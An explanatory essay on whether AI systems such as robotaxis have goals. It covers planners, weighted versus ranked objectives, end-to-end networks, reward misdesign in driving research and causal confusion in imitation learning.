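# Whether AI systems have goals: the self-driving car and the question of goals without sentience

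## What is being asked when we ask whether a machine has a goal?

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. A passenger orders one through an app, gets in and presses "Start ride". Software then picks the route from a detailed map, tracks the traffic with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and steers and brakes until the car stops at or near the address the passenger gave. Such trips are now ordinary. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) reports that one company, Waymo, provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. By then the service had reached 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

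Most people would say that a self-driving car's goal is to get its passenger to the destination safely. Waymo, which makes such cars, uses similar language when it invites passengers to relax while its software is "getting them to their destination safely". Hardly anyone who talks this way believes that the car feels anything. The question is whether the car still literally has a goal, or whether saying so is shorthand for facts about engineers, passengers and code.

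### Three questions in one sentence

When a self-driving car drives to a railway station, we might say that its goal is to get there. Someone who doubts this may doubt that there is any goal in the machine at all, that the goal is the car's own rather than somebody else's, or that the car has any inner life. These doubts are independent, and many arguments about machines go wrong because one person answers a doubt that the other never had.

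*Goal-based agents*, a University of Oxford course page, contrasts a robot hoover with an autonomous car. The hoover cleans the room through simple movements its designers chose, but nothing in its program represents a clean room. The car, by contrast, needs a destination to choose the correct turn at a junction. Both machines succeed at their tasks. Whether both have goals depends on whether "goal" should refer to the outcome a machine's behaviour reliably produces or to a target inside the machine.

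A separate question is whose goal it is. The passenger wants to reach the station, and Waymo wants passengers to arrive safely and pay. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) imagine a clockmaker who knows that a clock's owner will fly to Australia on a certain date and builds in a mechanism that moves the hands by six hours at the right moment. The clock then shows the right time, but "the intelligence seems to belong to the clock's designer". One might similarly think that a self-driving taxi's goal belongs to the people who built it or ride in it. A *derived goal* is one that a thing has only because someone made it or uses it for that purpose. A fork, for example, has the purpose of holding food only because people eat with it. But a human cab driver also gets the destination from the passenger, and we do not usually conclude that the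 driver has no goal, so something may have a goal of its own even if that goal came from someone else.

The passenger dozing on the back seat feels the warmth of the heater without steering towards anything, so experience can occur without the pursuit of a goal. People disagree about whether the pursuit of a goal can occur without experience. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) discusses a list of indicators that Butlin and colleagues drew up in 2023 for assessing whether an AI system is conscious. One of them is learning from feedback and selecting outputs so as to pursue goals. The list therefore counts pursuing goals as some evidence for consciousness, which is a much weaker claim than that having a goal requires consciousness. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) points out that, in a minimal sense, even simple learning programs that play tic-tac-toe can pursue goals. It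 also describes a more demanding kind of agency, based on beliefs, desires and intentions, and treats it as an open question whether beliefs and desires of that kind have to feel like something.

### The vocabulary, on one trip

In the most minimal sense, a *goal* is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about. On this trip, that outcome is the passenger arriving outside the station unhurt. The definition leaves open whether something without a mind can have a goal, since that is the question in dispute. Goals need not be precise or written down. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) allows for goals that nobody has articulated and that observers infer from what an entity does.

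The passenger either reaches the station or does not, so the goal alone can't rank the routes that get there. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* notes that many sequences of actions will get a taxi to its destination, but some are quicker, safer or cheaper than others. To rank them, designers need an *objective function*, a formula that scores possible outcomes or actions. They build or train the system to maximize this score, or to minimize it if the formula measures something undesirable. For the taxi, the formula might deduct some points for each minute of delay and many more for each near miss.

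A *policy* is the rule, written or learned, that maps what a system observes to what it does. "If the car in front is braking, brake" is part of one. A policy can work very well without mentioning the station or a score. Russell and Norvig give the example of a calculator's square-root program, which computes correct answers without explicitly representing the standard for judging them. The *planner* in a driving system compares possible future paths and selects one. When a cyclist ahead wobbles, the planner compares dropping back with moving over, and its choice sets the car's path, speed, lane and steering for the next few seconds.

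*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system's pursuit of some goal explains its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) treats it as a quantity that one can compute. Suppose a robotaxi is taking passengers to a station and the police close its usual freeway exit. The car takes the next exit and doubles back. If the police close that exit too, it takes surface streets. The better "it is heading for the station" predicts the car's turns across changes like these, the more goal-directed the car is. A tram on fixed rails also gets its passengers to the station, but it would score low because a blocked track stops it.

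*Consciousness* means having any subjective experience. *Sentience* is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A passenger who sees the grey road going by is conscious, and one who dislikes a hard stop is also sentient. The car's accelerometer registers the same stop as a number. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems built on language models, draws this distinction and adds that abilities such as spatial navigation can in principle exist without either consciousness or sentience. It gives the example of a thermostat. Saying that the device "finds" a room too cold helps us predict when the heating will come on, even without evidence that the device has an inner life.

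### What "primary and secondary goals" runs together

People often say that the car has a primary goal and some secondary ones. This wording is fine in conversation, but it covers four different things that behave differently when circumstances change.

Safe arrival at the station is the *main objective*. A *secondary objective* is one that the formula also scores for its own sake, but with less weight or lower rank. Passenger comfort is the usual example. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training models to produce "safe, comfortable, and compliant" driving, partly in simulation, where the software receives rewards or penalties for its actions.

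A toy formula with invented numbers shows how the weighting works. Let the cost of a path be

cost = 10 × danger + discomfort,

with danger and discomfort each rated from 0 to 10. The cyclist wobbles. Braking hard has danger 1 and discomfort 6, so it costs 16. Braking late and gently has danger 3 and discomfort 1, so it costs 31, and the planner brakes hard. Now suppose that the road is emptier and that gentle braking also has danger 1. It costs 11, and the planner picks it. Comfort counted both times; in the first case safety outweighed it. A notice to riders in Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* fits this ordering, though it does not reveal the company's actual formula: the system is cautious and defensive by design, so riders may notice more sudden braking than they are used to.

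A *constraint* works differently. Suppose a closed road would take the car round the cyclist with danger 0 and discomfort 0. The formula would rank this path best, with a total of 0. If the rule against closed roads is a constraint, the planner discards the path before comparing totals, however much time or discomfort it would save. If the designers had instead written the rule as a penalty of, say, 20 points, a bad enough traffic jam would make the planner choose the closed road.

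A system can treat the same traffic law either as a quantity to weigh against others or as a constraint. Russell and Norvig take the first approach in their list of desirable qualities for an automated taxi, which includes *minimising* violations of traffic laws alongside trip time, fuel, comfort and profit. They note that some of these conflict and will need trade-offs. After two days of riding in Waymo's vans, Tech Brew (2021) reported that the van would not let a passenger out in a fire lane, as a human driver might, so the passenger had to accept another spot nearby and walk. This looks like a constraint to the rider, although a very large penalty would look the same.

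The fourth item is the *subgoal*, an intermediate step that a system pursues only because it leads to a further goal. To reach the station, the car has to leave the freeway, and to leave the freeway, it has to get into the exit lane. Subgoals can contain smaller steps. The Oxford course material describes a planner that works with large steps such as "move from junction A to junction B", each made up of many smaller steering and acceleration actions. Philosophers and AI researchers also call subgoals *instrumental* goals, and contrast them with *terminal* goals, which are ends in themselves.

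One can usually tell a subgoal from a secondary objective by taking away the further goal and seeing what is left. Waymo lets riders change the destination during a trip. Suppose a passenger heading for the station chooses a museum further down the freeway instead. Being in the exit lane for the station is no longer useful and may even be a nuisance. It would also have stopped being useful once the car had left the freeway and completed that step. Smooth braking matters as much as it did before, and would still matter if the passenger cancelled and the car only had to pull over. The car must also still avoid the closed road.

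Whether comfort is a subgoal or a secondary objective depends on whose formula one is reading. Waymo may care about comfort only because jolted passengers do not come back, in which case comfort is a subgoal for the company and a secondary objective for the car. Comfort can also be a subgoal for the software, if it matters only as a way to earn money. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes a taxi program that gets no tips from passengers it has shaken up, and that learns from the missing tips to avoid violent manoeuvres.

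### Two positions, and why alignment researchers care

On one view, the car literally has the goal of getting its passenger there safely, because having a goal depends on how behaviour is organised, not on feeling. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability, similarly defines agents as goal-oriented in that they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. It expressly does not claim that they want those outcomes or take satisfaction in them.

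The opposing view is that the goal belongs to the people who built or hired the car, or exists only in a description that an observer finds convenient. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that most philosophers think AI agents have no real goals, because they do not deliberate about ends they have set themselves. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is sceptical for a different reason, holding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

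Much technical writing does not specify which sense of "goal" it means. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, includes "explicit or implicit objectives" in its definition of an AI system. It illustrates implicit objectives with a self-driving system that complies with traffic rules but does not ["know"](OECD) that the rules serve to protect lives.

*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) calls something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. It counts systems that drive cars as agents, and acknowledges that the definition is shallow. In their 1995 textbook, Russell and Norvig listed "safe, fast, legal, comfortable trip, maximize profits" under "Goals", with a footnote saying that these need not be represented inside the agent and only describe the measure for judging its design. But in the later edition, the same words appear under "Performance Measure".

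Whether machines have goals, or we only speak as if they do, matters for *AI alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Suppose a fleet of robotaxis keeps dropping passengers two streets short of their destinations, and an engineer says the system has the wrong goal. If machines have goals, the engineer is diagnosing a fault in the machine. Something in it steers towards quick drop-offs, perhaps, and we should expect it to find new ways of making them in a new city, or after a patch has blocked the old way. If goals are only a manner of speaking, the engineer has reported that the cars aren't doing what the company wants, but has not explained why.

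Arguments about more powerful systems rely on the first reading, often without stating it, so readers rarely notice the assumption. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* criticises writing on AI risk for tending to assume a superintelligent system that maximises some score over the long term, and then inferring that it will pursue subgoals that serve almost any end, such as gathering resources. Some worries would remain even if we rejected that assumption. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) holds that the ends of artefacts come from outside them, which is close to what sceptics about machine goals say, but it still expects complex artefacts to behave in ways that no designer fully anticipated.

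## Where are the goals in a self-driving car?

Older self-driving systems use layers of software. Each layer receives a target from the layer above and works out a more detailed target for the layer below. Engineers write what each layer should aim for into the code, so they know where to look if they suspect the car has the wrong goal. Many newer systems replace most of these layers with a single trained neural network, so there may be no line of code that states a goal.

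### One trip, from the app to the brakes

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, divides driving into three types of effort. *Strategic* effort is deciding whether, when and where to go, and by which roads. *Tactical* effort is manoeuvring in traffic, which includes deciding when to change lanes or overtake and how fast to drive. *Operational* effort is making split-second corrections to the steering, brakes and accelerator, such as those that keep a car in its lane.

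SAE's better-known levels of automation, which run from 0 to 5, measure how much of the driving a system does without human help. A robotaxi is at Level 4. The new edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026) sums up that level as "automated driving under defined conditions, with human driving not needed to mitigate risk".

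The passenger performs a strategic function when she types the station into the app. In the 2021 edition, SAE International excludes strategic functions from the "dynamic driving task", its name for the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, and treats them as the user's to determine even when navigation software helps. In a ride-hailing fleet, software may also choose the timing, the route and even the destination, but "in accordance with purposes defined by the user", meaning whoever dispatches the cars. SAE's vocabulary therefore assigns the purpose of a trip to people rather than the car. SAE does not argue for this convention, but it fits the way engineers divide the work, since no part of the driving software evaluates whether the passenger should go to the station.

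A *router* receives the destination as a point on a digital map and searches for the best sequence of roads. "Best" usually means fastest, so its objective function is roughly the expected travel time. It passes down instructions such as "leave the freeway at exit 12 and turn left". The router works only at this strategic level and does not deal with the cyclist ahead or the lorry in the next lane.

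A *behaviour layer* receives these instructions and the sensors' picture of nearby traffic, then picks a manoeuvre: stay in lane, move right, give way or overtake. Its target for the next minute may be a subgoal from the route, such as getting into the exit lane.

The planner receives the manoeuvre and scores many possible paths for carrying it out, each a few seconds long. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) describes one such planner, built largely at NVIDIA Research and tested in simulation. At each step the simulated car can accelerate or brake while steering left, right or straight ahead. That gives six combinations per step and 7,776 (6⁵) paths over five steps. A graphics processor generates and compares them all in under 0.04 seconds, and the planner then adjusts the highest-scoring path slightly to raise its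 score. The car drives the first stretch of that path while the planner starts again with new information. The planner can produce seven to ten plans a second.

The station plays almost no part at this stage, because a path that lasts a few seconds cannot reach it. The planner's formula instead rewards progress along the route. The passenger's choice of destination affects which paths score well, but the planner would work the same way if the route led to an airport or in a circle.

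Both the behaviour layer and the planner do tactical work in SAE's sense. The *controller* does the operational work. It receives the path and adjusts the steering, brakes and accelerator to keep the car on it. A common type, the PID controller, corrects according to how far the car is from the path, how much error has built up and how quickly the error is changing. It resembles a thermostat, but it corrects distance from the path instead of temperature.

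*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a more elaborate controller. Its target is a reference path, such as the middle of the lane, but it must also follow ranked rules, such as keeping clear of pedestrians. In one version, a rule about parked cars or pedestrians applies only once the sensors have detected one. If no combination of steering and braking satisfies every rule, the software relaxes the least important rules first, then more important ones if necessary. It never relaxes the car's physical limits, such as its maximum braking.

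Some of the car's targets come from its designers rather than the passenger. If a Level 4 car's equipment fails, the car has to reach what SAE International calls a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In one of SAE's examples, the car turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. The station no longer affects what the car does, and the car is working toward a target its designers chose in advance for every trip.

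No single layer contains the whole goal of carrying the passenger safely to the station. The router holds the destination, the planner's formula covers most of what concerns safety, and the controller only follows a line. This division doesn't show that the car has only several smaller goals, because a human driver also consists of parts with narrower jobs. The muscles in her ankle carry no information about the station when she brakes, but she is still going there. If the car has the goal, it has it because of how the layers work together, with the destination at the top limiting what every layer below it does.

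### Adding up the costs

The planner's formula has to combine conflicting objectives. One way to do this is a *weighted sum*, like the toy formula for the wobbling cyclist.

Suppose a van has stopped in the robotaxi's lane and the planner has found three ways to deal with it. The crash risks in this invented example are far higher than any real operator could accept.

| Path | Crash risk | Time over the centre line | Delay |
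|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait behind the van | 0.00001 | 0 s | 40 s |
| B: cross the centre line | 0.0001 | 4 s | 3 s |
| C: squeeze past within the lane | 0.001 | 0 s | 2 s |

The designers have chosen these weights:

cost = 10,000 × crash risk + 1 × seconds over the line + 0.2 × seconds of delay

Waiting costs 0.1 for the risk and 8 for the delay, or 8.1 in all. Crossing the line costs 1 + 4 + 0.6 = 5.6, and squeezing past costs 10 + 0.4 = 10.4. The planner picks the lowest cost and crosses the line. Small changes to the weights change its choice:

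| Weights | A: wait | B: cross | C: squeeze past | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8.1 | 5.6 | 10.4 | B |
| Delay weight halved to 0.1 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 10.2 | A |
| Delay weight back at 0.2, crash weight cut to 1,000 | 8.01 | 4.7 | 1.4 | C |

All three versions of the car have the same objectives, and an engineer could truthfully say that each one values safety, lane discipline and punctuality. But one waits behind the van, one pulls out into the oncoming lane and one scrapes past the van. We can predict little about what a system will do from its objectives unless we also know how it trades them off.

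A weight works like an exchange rate. With the original weights, a crash that is certain to happen counts as much as 50,000 seconds of delay, or nearly 14 hours. Despite this apparently strong preference for safety, the planner accepts ten times the crash risk, and four seconds on the wrong side of the road, to save the passenger 37 seconds. If the other two weights stay the same, it still crosses the line for any crash weight between about 4,700 and 37,800. It squeezes past at lower weights and waits at higher ones.

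Engineers can set such weights by hand or fit them to data. One family of methods, *inverse reinforcement learning*, starts from recordings of human drivers and searches for weights under which the drivers' choices score best. If most drivers pull out round a stopped van, the method searches for weights that make path B score best. The resulting weights describe a trade-off that the drivers may never have put into words.

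The planner also has to estimate when the van will leave and how likely a crash is. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) explains a mathematical model for this kind of situation, the *partially observed Markov decision process*. The system cannot see the full state of the world, so it keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities as observations arrive, and picks the action with the best expected total of present and future rewards. Engineers call the set of probabilities a "belief", but this technical term does not settle whether the car believes anything. Roff thinks it is absurd to hold the car to a moral duty not to kill, but not at all absurd to question the engineers who chose its objectives. One can accept her point about responsibility and still think that the car has those objectives once the engineers have chosen them.

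### Ranking the objectives

When objectives are weighted, a large enough gain in convenience can outweigh some extra danger. Designers who don't want this trade-off can rank the objectives instead. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe the ranking method used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company where they worked, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

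In a *rulebook*, a rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score. An outcome is a whole course of events on the road, including what the other vehicles do. A score of 0 means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, one could give 0 to a car that never exceeds the limit and 1 to any car that does. But once a car has exceeded the limit, perhaps to get out of danger, slowing down again does not lower its score. Censi and colleagues prefer to score the length of time above the limit, or that time multiplied by the size of the excess. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can. No outcome is forbidden, because sometimes every available outcome is terrible and the planner still has to choose the least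 terrible.

The rulebook then ranks the rules by priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. In the simplest case, a car is driving too fast to stop before an obstacle and can either hit it or swerve across a double line. If "do not collide" ranks above "do not cross the double line", swerving is better, however long the car spends over the line.

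The order can be *partial*, meaning the designers may leave two rules unranked relative to each other. In a second obstacle example, a car can get stuck behind the obstacle, pass close to it within the lane, or cross the lane boundary and pass at a comfortable distance by a shorter or a longer path. Being blocked is the worst violation and path length matters least. "Stay in the lane" and "keep clear of obstacles" fall in between, with neither above the other. The rulebook therefore ranks every way of passing above being stuck, and the shorter wide path above the longer one, but it does not rank passing close against passing wide until somebody adds a priority between the two middle rules.

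Censi and colleagues ran this case with a stationary vehicle and the planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. The planned path crossed the lane boundary when clearance was ranked higher than lane keeping, and stayed in the lane and passed close to the vehicle when the ranking was reversed. These paths are much like B and C in the van example, and swapping two items in a list was enough to switch between them.

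In another experiment, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead and moved towards the car, which could not stop in time. One of them was in the car's own lane, driving against the direction of traffic. When the planner treated all collisions alike, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. The researchers then ranked collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse than those caused by others. With this ranking, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed. A passenger would hardly think of avoiding blame as an objective, but a manufacturer has an obvious interest in it.

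Rulebooks can still use weights, because designers can give several rules the same rank and merge them into one weighted sum. In a third experiment, Censi and colleagues did this with a rule against changing lanes too near a junction and a rule against sharp turns, and the path depended on the weight they gave to turning. nuTonomy's production code contained about 15 rules at the time. The researchers estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups. They thought that national and global regulations should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate, because engineers should not make such choices alone.

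Ranking the objectives can leave the car stuck behind the van. Suppose that crash risk comes first, delay second and time over the centre line third. Waiting has the lowest crash risk, so the planner waits without comparing delays. It scores its options again several times a second, but waiting is the safest each time, so the car stays behind the van until it leaves, even if the van's driver has gone to lunch. A lower-ranked objective matters only when the options tie on everything above it, and two estimates of crash risk almost never tie exactly.

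One remedy is to treat all crash risks below a threshold, such as 0.0002, as equal. Waiting and crossing the line then tie, squeezing past is eliminated, and the car crosses the line because that causes less delay. The order of the remaining objectives still matters. If the designers had ranked the centre line above delay, the car would keep waiting even with the threshold, because waiting spends no time over the line. Many rules in a rulebook have a threshold built in. "Stay at least one metre from parked vehicles" gives the same score of 0 to every path that keeps a metre away, so ties are common and lower-ranked rules can decide between the tied paths.

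A threshold lets the planner trade some safety for time, which the ranking was supposed to prevent. A risk of 0.00019 counts as no worse than one of 0.00001, so the planner will take the higher risk to save a single second. Each choice may be reasonable, but a fleet that passes 10,000 vans at a risk of 0.0001 each time will have one crash on average.

Veer and colleagues show that one can also turn a ranking into a sum. Each rule is either met or not met, and meeting it earns more points than meeting all the lower-ranked rules together. Suppose the van has three rules, in this order: crash risk below 0.0002, delay below 10 seconds, and no time over the centre line. With the researchers' constant, the rules are worth about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01 points. Waiting meets the first and third rules and earns 10.13. Crossing the line meets the first and second and earns 12.16, and squeezing past meets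 the second and third and earns 6.05. A small extra term, which cannot overturn this order, separates paths that meet the same rules. This method is faster than trying the rules in every combination, because it solves two problems, where the other approach might have to solve 2^N for N rules. So an engineer who finds a weighted sum in a planner's code can't conclude from that alone that its designers let comfort compensate for danger. That depends on how the terms work and how steeply the weights rise.

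*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) takes 19 driving objectives from earlier work and gives each a formula. Because 19 rules allow more than 10^35 orders, the researchers sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups. Rules against collisions come first, and rules about the structure of the road come second. Progress towards the destination and passenger comfort come last. The order can change with the circumstances. For an ambulance on duty, for example, progress may rank above staying on the correct side of the road. The paper contrasts this approach with established test suites such as nuPlan and NAVSIM, which combine collision avoidance, progress and comfort into a single weighted score.

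To check the ranking against human judgement, Chang and colleagues used a dataset of 92 traffic scenes in which people had compared pairs of possible paths. Their ranking agreed with the majority preference in 80.9% of comparisons, close to the rate of about 84% at which a typical individual agrees with the majority. The test left out progress and comfort because of limits in the data, so it cannot show how people weigh safety against arriving on time. It did show that the wording of a rule matters as well as its rank. When the researchers checked only whether the centre of the car, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road, the ranking's result changed in 69 comparisons.

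Both the nuTonomy scheme and the 2026 ranking put reaching the destination near the bottom, although most people would name it first if asked what the car is trying to do. A car parked in a garage would satisfy almost every higher-ranked rule. But on an ordinary stretch of road, many paths satisfy all of those rules, and progress toward the destination determines which one the car takes. An objective can therefore rank almost last and still account for most of the car's movement.

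### Driving without a list

In *end-to-end* driving, one neural network turns data from the cameras and other sensors into a path, or even steering and braking commands. Tesla and the British company Wayve have built their driving systems around such networks, and NVIDIA has released models of the same type. Such a network can replace the behaviour layer and the planner without using a formula that weighs crash risk against delay. It still needs directions from a router, because the camera images don't show where the passenger wants to go.

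Training usually begins with *imitation learning*. Each training example consists of a few seconds of sensor data and the path that a human driver then took. The network outputs a path, a program measures how far it is from the human's, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference. After very many examples, the network's paths look much like those of human drivers. The objective function scores how closely the network's path matches the recorded one, and it need not include terms for crashes, comfort or the law. The network learns to avoid crashes because the people in the recordings avoided them.

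Imitation alone has weaknesses. It penalises half a metre of error on an empty road as much as half a metre of error towards a cyclist. The recordings also contain few examples of how to recover from a mistake, because good drivers seldom make serious ones. A second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, can help with both problems. The network drives, usually in simulation, and receives a score for what happens. The training procedure then makes the choices that led to good scores more likely. Waymo's 2025 account of its training includes simulated driving with rewards and penalties of this kind.

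The score may look the same as a planner's formula, with a large penalty for collisions and smaller ones for delay and hard braking. But the layered system uses its formula many times a second on the road, while a trained network does not use the score after training. Roff stresses how much experience such learning takes. In one project she describes, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University let a drone crash more than 11,500 times while it learned to navigate. Nobody can train a car that way in traffic, which is one reason simulation matters so much.

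Suppose an end-to-end car meets the stopped van and crosses the centre line. It behaves like the planner with the original weights, but it may do so without any part of the running system computing 5.6 for that path or 8.1 for waiting. The network may have learned to associate a stopped van and a clear oncoming lane with a path like this one. Or it may have learned something that works like a comparison of costs, spread over millions of internal numbers that nobody labelled. We cannot tell which from its behaviour at this one van.

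The difference matters when engineers want to change the car's priorities. If a company decides that its cars pull out too readily, the engineers of a layered system can raise the crash weight from 10,000 to 40,000, and the car will wait behind the van. The engineers of an end-to-end system have no such number to edit. They have to change the training examples or the reward, retrain the network and test whether the new version waits. It may also have become hesitant at junctions.

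Many designs are possible between these extremes. A network can propose several paths and a conventional formula can choose among them, or a separate program can reject any proposed path that breaks a written rule. In such a car, some of the objectives are in the code, and any others would be in the network.

The designs can be hard to tell apart from outside the car. Chang and colleagues open with two real incidents. In one, a scooter rider falls into the road in front of a Waymo car, which swerves into the next lane and nearly crosses into oncoming traffic. In the other, from a 2025 post by Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla enters the oncoming lane to go round a large puddle. The researchers describe the Waymo car as putting collision avoidance above lane keeping, and the Tesla as putting comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. These descriptions fit what the cars did, but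 a ranked list, a weighted sum or a network that had copied human drivers could each have produced either manoeuvre. The Tesla's objective is also uncertain, since a driver might go round deep water for safety rather than comfort.

Chang and colleagues also ran two driving programs through simulated scenes and scored both against their ranked rules. One followed a given path with a PID controller, and the other was a network trained by reinforcement learning. In everyday scenes without pedestrians or cyclists, the PID program broke at least one rule in 76.6% of runs and the network in 96.9%. These figures are high partly because the test software searched for conditions that would cause failures. The researchers could score a program against the rules whether or not it contained them. Even a good score would not have shown that the network contained the rules, because a program can obey rules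 it doesn't contain.

For an end-to-end car, the formula the engineers wrote may exist only on the computers where they trained the network. The car carries the trained network, which may tend towards outcomes other than those the formula rewarded. The formula may also have been a poor statement of what the engineers wanted.

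## Is safe transport what the car actually pursues?

A self-driving car involves three different objectives. The *intended objective* is what the makers want, such as safe transport. The *written objective* is what the code or the training signal scores. The *learned objective* is what the finished system steers towards. Similarly, a driving school wants its pupils to drive safely, the examiner deducts marks for failing to check the mirrors, and one pupil learns to turn her head whenever the examiner is looking at her.

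If all three matched, it would hardly matter which one we called the car's goal, but any two of them can come apart.

### What researchers wrote down

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines 19 papers on training driving programs with reinforcement learning. These programs were research systems, not robotaxis in service, so the audit shows how researchers wrote objectives at the time. Each paper had a *reward function*, the formula that scores the program's driving during training.

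AI textbooks advise designers to reward the outcome they want and leave the method to the program. In 13 of the 19 papers, the researchers instead rewarded rules of thumb about how to drive, such as staying near the middle of the lane, steering straight, overtaking or not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but penalising lane changes also penalises moving over for a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. One team noticed a similar effect in its racing simulation, where the cars did not take the best line round the track, partly because the reward formula gave them points for staying in the centre.

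Fuel cost can also conflict with safety, but Knox and colleagues see an important difference between saving fuel and keeping the car in the middle of the lane. People want to save fuel, so a formula with the right weights should sometimes trade a little of something else for it. Nobody wants the car in the middle of the lane for its own sake, so a program that gets very good at staying there may be giving up something people do want.

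The researchers then compared two cases with an obvious ranking. In one, the car stays parked. In the other, it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both scores for nine of the papers, sometimes with extra information from the authors. Seven of the nine functions gave the crash a higher score than staying parked.

For example, suppose a program earns one point for every 100 metres of a 10-kilometre trip and loses 20 points for a collision. A parked car scores 0. A car that crashes halfway scores 30, because it earned 50 points before the collision. The designer penalised crashing, but the penalty only cancels out two kilometres of progress.

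The flaw would not make the trained car crash on purpose. Arriving safely earns 100 points, so a program that can arrive safely will do so. The flaw matters when a safe arrival is uncertain, because the formula then determines how much risk is worth taking.

To measure that risk, Knox and colleagues calculated an *indifference point*, the crash rate at which a formula scores driving and staying parked equally. Let *p* be the probability of arriving safely, and suppose that the only alternative is a crash halfway. The indifference point is the value of *p* for which

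score for staying parked = *p* × score for arriving + (1 − *p*) × score for crashing.

A stricter invented formula gives 0 for staying parked, 100 for arriving and −900 for crashing halfway. Driving and staying parked then have the same average score when *p*, the probability of arriving, is 0.9, since 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0. At that probability, there are nine full trips of 10 kilometres and one half trip for every crash, or 95 kilometres in total. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked for any driver who averages more than 95 kilometres between crashes. To raise that threshold to a million kilometres, the designer would have to set the score for a crash at about minus ten million.

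The seven functions that rated a crash above staying parked set no limit on crashes, since they would rate driving higher even if every trip ended in a collision. The other two set a very loose limit. For comparison, the researchers calculated a crash rate for drunk teenagers by multiplying the rate of police-reported collisions among American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, an estimate of how much drunkenness raises the risk. Even the strictest function would have rated driving above staying parked for a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. The human figures are rough, and one of the nine functions came from the racing simulation, which shouldn't be held to public-road standards, but neither caveat comes close to accounting for a gap of that size.

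A practical argument for small crash penalties is that an untrained program crashes constantly, and if it loses ten million points each time, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a program that already drives tolerably, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper level as the program improves. The proper level stays the same throughout training because a crash is equally bad however well the car currently drives.

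The defence does explain how researchers used these formulas. Eight of the research teams described how they had arrived at their reward functions, and all eight had adjusted the numbers by trial and error until the program drove acceptably. They used the formula as a tool for producing good driving and judged it by the results. It would be wrong to read its numbers as a statement of what the researchers valued, or to assume that the formula described safe transport because they wanted safe transport.

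Some later designs are better. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes one penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed at impact, so the penalty for hitting something at 10 metres per second is about four times the penalty at 5. Other designs penalize hitting a person more than hitting an object, or deduct points whenever a collision is only seconds away. But many of the functions in the review gave the same penalty for a slow scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at speed, and nine of the publications left out comfort. Some rewarded speed or distance in any direction, so a program could earn points by driving away from its destination.

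The formula could also still favor crashing. If an obstacle blocks the road and the formula deducts points for every second of waiting, the deductions can eventually exceed the penalty for driving into the obstacle. The ranked rules of Censi and colleagues and Chang and colleagues avoid this because they put avoiding collisions above making progress.

### What training leaves behind

Even a well-chosen training signal does not determine what a network learns. In imitation learning, the written objective is to match a human driver's recorded actions, but a network can do this for the wrong reason.

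*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns when to brake from pictures taken inside a car. The pictures show the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light is on in nearly every picture where the driver is braking, so the network can score very well with the rule "brake if the light is on". This rule is useless on the road because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake, so the network won't start braking when a pedestrian steps out. If someone covers the dashboard before training, the network has less information but has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

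This kind of mistake is called *causal confusion*. The network relies on something that accompanies the right action instead of what caused the human to take it. The brake light is an illustration, but the researchers produced the same effect in simple control tasks and video games by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. The networks then became better at predicting the expert's next move but worse at playing.

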